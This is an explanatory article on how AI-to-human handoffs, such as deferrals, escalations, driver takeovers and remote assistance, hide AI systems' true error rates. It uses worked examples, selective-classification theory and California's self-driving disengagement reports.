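# How handoffs to humans hide the true error rates of AI agents

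## What a handoff is and how it changes an error rate

A handoff is the transfer of all or part of a case from an AI system to a person. A case can be an X-ray, a customer's complaint or a drive across town. Most AI systems in use hand off some of their cases, which makes it harder to tell how often the AI gets things wrong and whether it does so more or less often than people do.

A published error rate often covers only the cases that the AI finished, which tend to be the easier ones. The human error rate it is compared with often comes from people who had to handle every case they received. The AI can therefore show a lower error rate than people even if it errs more often than they do on every kind of case.

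### Four ways a case reaches a person

The simplest handoff is a deferral, in which the AI gives no answer and leaves the decision to a person. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheme for British hospitals. Software would report the X-rays it classes as normal without a radiologist, and radiologists would read the rest. British law does not yet allow this, because a human must sign every report. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, can also give up partway through, which is called an escalation.

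A person can also take over a case from an AI that has not asked for help. In August 2024 Alibaba tested a customer-service agent on its shopping site Taobao, with human workers supervising the chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,069 of the agent's chats. Supervisors stepped in on their own judgement in 12.3% of them. A monitoring algorithm escalated another 44.1% because the agent couldn't handle the request, and 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. The agent finished the other 35.0% alone. In a self-driving car, the equivalent of a handoff is a disengagement, when the system or the person on board switches off the automated driving. Operators' reports of disengagements are also flawed.

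Some cases never reach the AI because its operator has ruled out the conditions in advance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, paused its service across the San Francisco Bay Area on 23 November 2026 ahead of forecast storms and very high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). People who travel in such weather ride with human drivers, and any crashes go into the human statistics. Exclusions can also make the AI's record look worse. Earlier that month, Waymo had stopped its driverless freeway rides after a California ban (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so losing them could raise Waymo's crash rate per mile.

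Exclusion is easy to overlook because nobody logs a handoff. The 35.0% in the Taobao experiment leaves out the 94.2% of chats that Alibaba had already classed as unsuitable for the agent. With those included, the agent's coverage, the share of all cases that an AI keeps, is about 2%.

Finally, a person can advise while the AI stays in charge, which is known as remote assistance. Waymo's cars send questions to remote workers and can use or reject the replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Their advice can cause errors as well as prevent them. A preliminary report by US crash investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an example from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus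 that was picking up children and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

A ride like that one contains a handoff, so strictly it is not a case the AI kept. But outsiders can't apply the strict count. In 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote workers help their cars, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

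### Three error rates

Kept cases are those that the AI finishes without a handoff. Three different error rates then become possible:

- The *kept-case error rate* is the AI's errors on kept cases divided by the number of kept cases.
- The *full-coverage error rate* is the rate the AI would have if it had to finish every case.
- The *whole-system error rate* is all the errors, by the AI and by the people who receive its handoffs, divided by all cases.

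Researchers call the error rate on the cases an agent keeps "selective risk". *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) credits Chow (1970) with describing the trade-off between errors and refusals, and cites El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) for the definitions of coverage and selective risk.

The kept-case and full-coverage rates can be far apart. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) measures the gap cleanly because its model answers every prompt, so the errors in the less confident answers can be counted. The model's error rate was 7.31% over all 1,218 test prompts, but 2.56% over the 975 answers in which it was most confident. By subtraction, the other 243 answers contained about 64 errors, a rate of 26%. Anyone who kept only the most confident 35% of answers could report no errors with the same model. In ordinary use nobody sees the answers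 that an AI withheld, so the full-coverage rate has to be estimated, or at least bounded.

A kept-case error rate should therefore be reported with its coverage, which varies widely. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven chest X-ray studies, in which the share of images that the AI sorted alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. In the one large study under real working conditions, the share was 54.8%.

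Coverage alone isn't enough to interpret a kept-case error rate, because the rate also depends on the mix of cases. The software that Subramanian and colleagues tested in India had 99.8% coverage and wrongly cleared 1,011 of about 1.01 million images, for a kept-case error rate of 0.1%. The software that Dyer and colleagues tested in Britain had 15.0% coverage and wrongly cleared 13 of 583, or 2.2%. The Indian system missed a third of all the abnormal X-rays in its sample, while the British system missed 0.4%. The Indian system's kept-case error rate was still about twenty times lower because abnormal images were very rare in its sample and very common in the British one.

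The whole-system error rate combines the work of the AI and of the people behind it. If $c$ is coverage, then

$$e_{\text{system}} = c \, e_{\text{kept}} + (1-c) \, e_{\text{handed}}$$

where $e_{\text{kept}}$ is the kept-case error rate and $e_{\text{handed}}$ is people's error rate on the cases they receive from the AI. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, write the same equation with success rates in place of error rates.

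### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive, 800 of them easy and 200 hard. The AI errs on 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. People do better on both, erring on 1% and 20%. The AI keeps 750 easy cases and 50 hard ones, and hands the other 50 easy and 150 hard cases to people. The table shows the expected number of errors in each group if the AI handles it and if people do.

| Cases | Number | Errors if the AI does them | Errors if people do them |
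|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, kept | 750 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Hard, kept | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Easy, handed over | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hard, handed over | 150 | 45 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 76 | 48 |

The AI makes 30 errors on the 800 cases it keeps, so its kept-case error rate is 3.75%. People who face all 1,000 cases make 48 errors, or 4.8%. The AI is worse than people at both easy and hard cases, and it looks safer only because a smaller share of its cases are hard. Hard cases are a fifth of what people face and a sixteenth of what the AI keeps. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

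On the same 800 cases, people would make 17.5 errors, or 2.19%, so the AI's 3.75% no longer looks good. This comparison is condition-matched, meaning that the AI and people face the same cases or the same mix of cases. If the AI had nobody to hand cases to, it would make 76 errors in 1,000 cases. This full-coverage error rate of 7.6% is about double the 3.75% that could be advertised.

The people who receive the handoffs make 30.5 errors on 200 cases, or 15.25%. Adding the AI's 30 errors gives 60.5 in 1,000 cases, an error rate of 6.05% for the whole system. Introducing the AI has therefore raised the number of errors from 48 to 60.5, even though its published error rate is well below the human one.

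Which figures to use depends on the question:

| Question | Figures |
|---|---|
| How often is an answer wrong, given that the AI chose to answer? | 3.75% |
| Is the AI better than people at the cases it keeps? | 3.75% against 2.19% |
| Could the AI do the whole job alone as well as people do? | 7.6% against 4.8% |
| Does the service make fewer errors with the AI in it? | 6.05% against 4.8% |
| Do people do better than the AI would on the cases it hands over? | 15.25% against 23% |

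(The 23% is the AI's 46 errors on the 200 cases it handed over.) No question in the table calls for 3.75% against 4.8%.

Companies publish comparisons of roughly that form. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a customer story about the payments firm, reported in 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats in its first month and was "on par with human agents" for customer satisfaction. OpenAI didn't mention comparing the assistant's chats with similar ones handled by people. If the assistant got simpler requests, equal scores would mean that people were doing better work, but the published figures don't show whether its requests were simpler.

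Wang and colleagues paired each chat that the Taobao agent finished alone with a similar chat that a person had handled from start to finish, using twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker. Customers rated the agent's chats 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale, though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week. If anything, the pairing may favour the agent, because chats that needed no escalation were probably easier in ways the twelve characteristics don't capture. These results come from a different company and system, so they don't refute Klarna's figure, but that figure lacked this kind of check.

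### Why people look worse once the AI arrives

In the worked example, people's error rate rises from 4.8% to 15.25% because three-quarters of their cases are now hard, up from a fifth. They are no worse at the job, and still err on 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. A manager who compared the AI's 3.75% with the staff's 15.25% would conclude that the AI was four times as reliable and might well give it more of the work, which would produce more errors.

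The same shift can make a forecast wrong. Someone planning to bring in the AI might use the old human error rate of 4.8% for $e_{\text{handed}}$. The formula then gives 0.8 × 3.75% + 0.2 × 4.8% = 3.96%, which is lower than the rate for people alone, but the true rate is 6.05%. Chatrath and colleagues caution that the cases a policy sends to people may be systematically harder, so the reviewers' success rate can change with the policy.

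People may also actually become less accurate. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who no longer see the normal X-rays could be left with a disproportionate share of complex or subtle ones, making them more tired and more likely to make errors. They might also lose some of their feel for what a normal image looks like. The worked example leaves out these effects, any of which would raise the 6.05%.

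### Handing off hard cases can be good design

Handoffs do reduce errors in the worked example. The AI alone would make 76, while the AI and the people it hands cases to make 60.5 in total. The service still makes more errors than people alone would, but only because people are better at every kind of case, so each case the AI keeps raises the expected number of errors.

The result changes if the AI errs on 0.5% of easy cases instead of 2%. If it keeps all 800 easy cases and hands over all 200 hard ones, it makes 4 errors and people make 40, for a whole-system error rate of 4.4%. That is lower than the rate for people alone (4.8%) or the AI alone (6.4%), even though people err on 20% of the cases they receive.

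AI systems also differ in how well they choose which cases to hand over. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. But under the study's assumptions about human reviewers, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's for the whole system to reach 76% accuracy. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was the better guide to which of its answers needed checking, a difference that a ranking by full-coverage error rate would not show.

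The fault, then, lies in reporting a kept-case error rate without its coverage, alongside a human rate from different cases. Better reporting requires more complete logs. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends following each case until the user has what they need or the session ends, and recording why the handoff happened and how the case came out. A log that stops at the handoff can't be used to calculate a whole-system error rate. In the worked example, it would include the AI's 30 errors but miss the 30.5 that came after the handoff.

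## What can be inferred from an error rate on chosen cases

The theory of handoffs began with classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as printed characters into categories. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $d$ for a handoff, where $d$ is between 0 and 1. If the classifier has a chance $p$ of being wrong about a case, the average penalty for answering is $p$. It should therefore answer when $p$ is at most $d$, and hand off the case otherwise. With $d = 0.1$, it answers when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

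Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the handoff rate alone. Lowering the threshold from 11% to 10% hands off cases that each have a 10–11% chance of error, so every hundred of them removes ten or eleven errors. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without anyone checking the answers. But this requires the true value of $p$ for every case, and a real AI has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each category.

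El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dealt with an AI that has to learn from examples without knowing the probabilities. They split it into two parts, one that produces answers and one that decides which answers to release. Number the cases from 1 to $N$. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the AI keeps case $i$ and 0 if it hands it off, and let $w_i$ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Coverage and the kept-case error rate are then

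$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad e_{\text{kept}} = \frac{\sum_i a_i w_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed when an AI can guarantee that it makes no errors. Suppose it is choosing among a finite number of candidate rules, one of which is always right. If it answers only when all the rules that fit its training examples agree, it will never err, and the more examples it has, the fewer cases it needs to hand off. With infinitely many candidate rules, it may have to hand off every case to keep this guarantee, so an AI can have an error rate of zero without doing any work.

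Geifman and El-Yaniv applied these ideas to neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The operator chooses a target error rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and the method looks for the highest coverage that meets both. The operator can instead fix a minimum coverage and look for the lowest error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both versions. In either version, the error rate on kept cases depends partly on what the operator chose.

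### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate on the cases a model keeps at each level of coverage. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues, 2026) provides three points on such a curve. A model classified breast findings in 811 Brazilian patients as benign or malignant. Biopsies had established the right answer for every patient, so the researchers could check even the answers that a handoff would have withheld. In the table, the model keeps the patients it is most confident about.

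| Coverage | Patients kept | Errors among them | Kept-case error rate | Errors among the rest | Errors kept if handoffs were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 811 | 94 | 11.6% | none | 94 |
| 90% | 731 | 67 | 9.2% | 27 of 80 | 84.7 |
| 80% | 651 | 43 | 6.6% | 51 of 160 | 75.4 |

On a graph with coverage along the bottom, the error curve starts at 11.6% on the far right and falls towards the left as the model hands off more patients. The far left of such a curve is often jagged because the AI keeps so few cases there. If it keeps only ten, a single confident error puts the error rate at 10%.

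To compare methods with a single number, researchers usually use the area under the curve (AURC), which is the average error rate on kept cases over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident errors.

For example, suppose an AI ranks ten cases from most to least confident and gets one wrong. If the error ranks first, it makes up all of the kept cases when the AI keeps one, half when it keeps two, and so on down to a tenth when it keeps all ten. These error rates average 29.3%. If the error ranks second, the average drops to 19.3%. Moving the error from ninth to tenth lowers the average only from 2.1% to 1.0%.

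As a replacement, Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which divides the number of errors among the kept cases by the number of all cases instead of the number kept. In the ten-case example, each place the error moves down the ranking lowers the average by one percentage point, from 10% for first place to 1% for last.

The choice of measure affects which methods look best. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found one method that was more accurate than another and better at ranking its errors, yet scored worse on AURC. Most of the penalty came from a few of its 446 errors, which it had made with very high confidence on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

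It also helps to compare an AI's AUGRC with the scores for random and perfect ranking. If the AI hands off cases at random, its AUGRC is half its full-coverage error rate. If it ranks every error below every correct answer, its AUGRC is half the square of that rate. For the ultrasound model, these values are about 5.8% and 0.7%. The model scored 3.0%, a little over halfway from random to perfect.

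Both areas extend to full coverage, so calculating them requires the AI's answers on every case. Researchers with a test set have those answers, but the operator of a service usually has only the answers for cases the AI did not hand off.

### The missing term and its bounds

The AI's errors at full coverage are its errors on kept cases plus the errors it would have made on the others. Dividing by the number of cases gives

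$$e_{\text{full}} = c\, e_{\text{kept}} + (1-c)\, e_{\text{withheld}},$$

where $e_{\text{withheld}}$ is the error rate the AI would have had on the cases it handed off. The formula for the whole-system error rate looks similar, but its last term counts the errors of the people who receive those cases. For the ultrasound model at 90% coverage, the AI's own figures are 0.901 × 9.2% + 0.099 × 33.8% = 11.6%.

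Where $e_{\text{withheld}}$ is unknown, it must still lie between 0 and 100%. Putting in those two extremes gives

$$c\, e_{\text{kept}} \;\le\; e_{\text{full}} \;\le\; c\, e_{\text{kept}} + (1-c).$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI kept 80% and erred on 3.75% of those. Its error rate on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3% to 23%, depending on how many of the 200 handed-off cases it would have got wrong. People in that example err on 4.8% of all cases, so the AI's two published figures aren't enough to tell whether it could do the whole job as well as they do.

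The range of possible error rates is as wide as the share of cases handed off. The Taobao customer-service agent finished 35.0% of its chats alone, so the bounds on its error rate would be 65 percentage points apart. The bounds are loose even when few cases are handed off. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* gives enough data to test them. The 2.56% error rate on the most confident 80% of answers implies an overall rate between 2.1% and 22.0%, and the true rate was 7.31%.

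It is often reasonable to assume that the AI would do at least as badly on the handed-off cases as on the kept ones. This assumption raises the lower bound to the kept-case error rate and leaves the upper bound unchanged, so the range in the 1,000-case example becomes 3.75% to 23%.

A break-even figure is often more useful than the bounds. For the AI in that example to match people's 4.8% error rate, it would have to get (4.8% − 3%) / 0.2 = 9% of the handed-off cases wrong. Anyone who knows the work can then judge whether 9% is plausible for the cases that the AI found hardest. In the example, the AI's real error rate on those cases was 23%.

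### Better selection makes the gap wider

Rearranging the identity shows what the distortion depends on:

$$e_{\text{full}} - e_{\text{kept}} = (1-c)\,(e_{\text{withheld}} - e_{\text{kept}}).$$

If the AI hands off cases at random, the two rates on the right are equal on average and the gap disappears. In the last column of the ultrasound table, for example, 84.7 errors in 731 patients and 75.4 in 651 are both 11.6%. Low coverage alone therefore doesn't cause the gap. The gap appears when the AI is good at picking out its hard cases, as designers want it to be.

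*COVER* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from sleep medicine. A classifier assigns each 30-second stretch of a brain recording to a stage of sleep, and a score decides which of its answers to keep. The paper compares several scores, each of which kept 20,639 of the 42,308 answers. With the classifier's own confidence as the score, 1,467 of the kept answers were wrong, or 7.1%. A score that also drew on a second model left 867 errors, or 4.2%, and the worst score left 2,284, or 11.1%. The classifier's answers were the same each time, so its error rate on all 42,308 stretches did not change. A company whose published error rate falls from 7.1% to 4.2% may likewise have improved only its choice of cases.

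### Why similar cases can't fill the gap

Kept cases that resemble the handed-off ones give a sound estimate of the missing errors if the outcomes are "missing at random". This means that among cases with the same recorded features, those with missing outcomes would have gone wrong as often as the rest. Handoffs often break this condition.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, using bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes all come from defendants whom judges thought safe enough to release. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour describes meeting the same problem while helping a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that an AI would have refused, the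 repayment record showed which of them was right, but there was no such record when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved. The officers may also have noticed things about applicants that no form captured, so two applicants who look identical in the data may not have been equally risky.

How far this carries over to AI handoffs depends on who starts them. A supervisor who takes over a customer's chat may be reacting to something that isn't in the log, just as a loan officer might. When the AI hands off a case because its own confidence is low, everything behind the decision is on record. But if the AI always hands off cases below a certain confidence, it keeps none of those cases to learn from, and any estimate for them has to be extrapolated from easier ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*,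 warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels even when everything relevant is recorded.

Bounds can still settle some questions when the missing outcomes remain unknown. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk-scoring formula's recommendation in randomly selected bail hearings. The formula never decided a case alone, so the researchers couldn't measure its own error rate. To compare it with the judge, however, they could ignore every hearing where the two agreed, because both were right or both were wrong. When the two disagreed and the judge released the defendant, the researchers could see the outcome. The remaining hearings were those where the judge demanded cash bail and the formula would have released the defendant without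 it, which made up 9.4% of the hearings in which the judge didn't see the recommendation.

There were few enough of these cases to draw conclusions about some outcomes. The formula alone did significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, and it tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. By the same logic, it may help to log the answer an AI would have given before each handoff, since cases where that answer matches the person's drop out of the comparison.

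### Takeovers just before a crash

Researchers usually count crashes per mile because driving doesn't divide easily into separate cases. A human takeover cuts the automated part of a drive short. Medical statisticians often face similar interruptions, for instance when a patient moves away during a trial. Their usual method counts only the time before the interruption and assumes that patients who left faced the same risk afterward as similar patients who stayed.

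A takeover just before a crash breaks the assumption that observation stops for reasons unrelated to risk. The driver takes the wheel because a crash looks likely within seconds, so nobody observes what would have been the most dangerous stretch of automated driving on the trip. Statisticians call this informative censoring.

Suppose a fleet drives 1 million automated miles with 2 crashes and 100 takeovers, and each takeover removes one mile of automated driving. The usual method applies the observed crash rate to the missing 100 miles, which adds only 0.0002 expected crashes. But if 10 of the takeovers each prevented a crash, the fleet would have had 12 crashes without them, six times the observed number.

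Coverage in this example is 99.99% of miles, but crashes are so rare that the missing 0.01% could contain most of them. If each missing mile held at most one crash, the true number lies between 2 and 102.

Many takeovers don't prevent a crash. A driver may switch the system off to leave at a planned exit, or out of nervousness. A count of takeovers therefore can't replace a judgement about what would have happened without each one. The same judgement is needed when an office agent escalates a task that has started to go wrong, because the steps it finished are weak evidence of how the next ones would have gone.

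### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every handoff. In practice, a handoff does more harm when the person who receives it is likely to get the case wrong. Learning-to-defer methods account for this by training the AI to minimise the combined errors of the AI and the person.

In *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the AI can choose any of $n$ ordinary answers or an extra one, number $n+1$, that means "defer". If it answers, its loss is 1 for an error. If it defers, its loss is the person's error, plus a fixed penalty for the person's time if the designer adds one. Without that penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is less likely than the AI to be wrong about the case, however confident the AI is.

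An AI's error rate can be higher on the cases it keeps than on all cases, if each case goes to whichever of the AI or people errs less on that type. Suppose the AI errs on 30% of 500 blurred images and 3% of 500 clear ones, while people err on 40% and 1%. The AI then keeps the blurred images, and its error rate on kept cases is 30%, compared with 16.5% on all 1,000 images.

| Policy | Kept-case error rate | Whole-system error rate |
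|---|---|---|
| People do everything | none kept | 20.5% |
| The AI does everything | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| The AI hands off the blurred images, where it is least sure | 3% | 21.5% |
| The AI hands off the clear images, where people are better | 30% | 15.5% |

The policy with a 3% error rate on the cases it keeps produces the most errors overall, while the policy with a 30% rate produces the fewest, so a buyer who chose between the two systems by these rates would pick the wrong one.

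In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues compared an AI that had learned when to defer with one that deferred based only on its own uncertainty. The first gave more accurate results at every deferral rate. The best versions also outperformed both the human decision-maker alone and the AI alone.

Training such a system is difficult because errors are all-or-nothing, and standard training methods require a smooth quantity to reduce. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) supplied a smooth substitute that leads to the best policy given enough data and requires only samples of the expert's past decisions. But Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for simple linear models, which means that a fast method for every instance is unlikely to exist.

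Calculating the whole-system error rate requires knowing how accurate people are on the cases they receive. The basic theory treats the expert as fixed, although people's accuracy may change with their workload. Researchers have begun to relax this assumption, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). Some practical schemes assume that people make no errors. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) does so when it calculates which cases to send for review under a fixed budget. Under that assumption, the whole-system error rate is $c\,e_{\text{kept}}$, which in the 1,000-case example would be 3%, about half the true 6.05%.

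### Unequal effects on groups

So far each error rate has been an average over everyone. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that handing off uncertain cases can lower that average while widening the gap between some groups and the rest. They tested five sets of images and texts where models were known to rely on misleading clues. In chest X-rays, for example, a model can learn to detect fluid around the lung by looking for the tube that doctors insert to treat it. It then does poorly on undiagnosed patients, who have the fluid but no tube.

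In one test, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. As coverage fell from 100% to 50%, the error rate dropped from 35% to 25% in the worst-served group and from 23% to 5% in the next-worst group. The ratio between the two groups' error rates therefore rose from about 1.5 to 5.

In another test, on photographs of celebrities, the error rate for the worst-served group rose as the model handed off more cases. The model was wrong about this group more than half the time, often with high confidence. Handing off its least confident answers removed many correct ones, so confident errors made up a larger share of those that remained. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetrical confidence patterns, handoffs raise a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lower it if it starts below.

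They also tried a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model does worst on. This brought the groups' full-coverage error rates closer together, and handoffs then helped every group. To use the method, developers must know who belongs to which group during training, and they often don't.

Nazarov and colleagues found another kind of uneven effect in their ultrasound data. In a second test, they fixed the confidence threshold on one set of patients and applied it to others. The model kept 94.1% of the benign cases but 83.4% of the malignant ones. Malignant cases made up about a third of all patients and 58% of those handed off. Sending more cancers to doctors may be welcome if the doctors have time for them. But of the 221 malignant cases the model kept, it called 46 benign, an error rate of 20.8%. In the first test, at almost the same coverage, its error rate on kept cases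 for all patients was 9.2%.

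## What operators' own records of handoffs show

Companies that run AI systems have the fullest records of handoffs, because their software can log every takeover, request for help and transferred chat. Outsiders see only what companies choose to publish or regulators make them disclose. The longest public series comes from California, where companies testing self-driving cars reported their disengagements to the state for more than a decade.

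### California's disengagement reports

Any company with a permit to test self-driving cars on California's public roads had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly report on disengagements. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted if the technology had failed, or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. In a car with no driver, it counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to switch the system off. For each disengagement, the company had to describe the cause, the type of road, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. The company also had to report how many miles each car drove itself each month.

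Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, so a reader couldn't calculate a disengagement rate for each type of road. For example, a reader could count a company's disengagements on freeways but couldn't tell how many freeway miles it had driven.

Companies also counted disengagements differently. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures that each company decided for itself what a disengagement was. To decide whether safety had required a takeover, a company had to judge what the car would have done without it. If a test driver took the wheel because a cyclist was wobbling near the car, one company might report it, while another might replay the moment in a simulator, conclude that the car would have given the cyclist enough room, and leave it out.

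California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the rules that replaced the disengagement reports, describes the old reporting duty as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones. The regulation itself was narrower, so a company that followed it exactly would have reported fewer disengagements than one that followed the DMV's description.

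People usually quoted the miles driven per disengagement from the reports. A company could raise this figure by driving more easy miles. Suppose a car needs a takeover once every 5,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and once every 500 miles in a busy city centre. With the same software, it averages about 2,050 miles per disengagement if 16% of its miles are in the city, and about 645 if 75% are.

Some developers deliberately tested in harder driving conditions. The Robot Report quoted one who said of the company's testing ground, "we drive here because by doing so we get better faster." A company with that policy learns more from each mile, but its published figure looks worse. By 2020, even the companies leading the rankings were questioning the value of the data (Claims Journal, 2020). The data were still the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

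### The last full year of reports

The final reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California. The table shows totals for three of these companies, taken from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a summary of the DMV's data by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
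|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

Nuro's figure fell by more than two-thirds in a year, which chance can't explain. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in its 2025 miles, but it had 244. The totals don't show what changed. The software may have got worse. But the two averages are also almost the same as those in the example above, where the only change was a move from suburban to city roads. Nuro was preparing a robotaxi service in San Francisco with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, so it may have been testing a new vehicle or harder streets. It may also have told its drivers to take over sooner, or started to count takeovers it had left out before.

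The individual entries could narrow down the cause of the change. A jump in disengagements started by the system would suggest a technical problem, while a jump in those started by drivers on city streets would fit a change of route or instructions. But without the miles driven on each type of road, the entries couldn't show how much of the change came from the route.

Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against an Uber ballot measure, took the figures as evidence that Nuro's technology was unproven. It also wrote that Nuro's cars couldn't go 700 miles without human intervention, which misreads an average. If disengagements occur at random and average one every 646 miles, about a third of the gaps between them will be longer than 700 miles.

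The comparison between Zoox and Waymo is also fragile because Zoox's rate, which appears three times as good as Waymo's, is based on only 20 events. If Zoox had reported another 43 takeovers that year, less than one a week, its rate would have matched Waymo's. A slightly broader reading of "required" could have added that many.

The California DMV cautioned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, as well as all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge the public for rides. This last omission is large, because Waymo, the only company listed with such a permit in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April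 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to that overview.

This exclusion probably makes the companies' reported records look worse. Once a car handles an area well enough to carry paying passengers there, that driving can move to the deployment permit and out of the reports. The testing that remains is more likely to involve new places and new software.

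The mix of testing also changed from year to year. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) put the previous year's total at 4,498,066 miles, of which 552,895 were driverless. In the final year, driverless testing accounted for 4.192 million miles, more than seven times as many. A driverless car has no test driver to take over as a precaution, so its miles produce a different kind of disengagement, and probably fewer of them. Combining the two kinds of mile would make the industry appear to improve. The table probably leaves out the driverless miles, because the three companies' 2025 miles in it add up to about 4.7 million, close to the total for all testing with a driver.

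### What replaced the reports in 2026

New rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 ended disengagement reporting. The DMV said it had dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It agreed with companies, which had argued that test drivers often switch the system off for routine reasons and that other measures were more closely connected to safety.

There is a good case for that decision, because counting every takeover penalises a company for having cautious drivers. A company could also improve its score by telling drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make testing more dangerous. But a takeover also means that a person judged the car shouldn't continue alone. Most takeovers may be trivial, but the few that aren't can account for nearly all the danger in a test programme. The DMV could have kept the count and required companies to sort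 takeovers by cause and seriousness, but it chose measures that leave many of them out.

Which measures a company must report depends on its permit, as California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out:

| Measure | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that led a person to take over | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to take over |
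| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for driverless cars |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Required | Required | Required |

One improvement in the rules is that deployed services now have to report miles and immobilisations. But monthly reporting began only on 26 August 2026, and the last disengagement reports run only to November 2025. That appears to leave about nine months of testing with no public count of takeovers of either kind.

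#### System failures

The new rules define a system failure as a malfunction that stops the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". Companies report a failure only if a person took over in response.

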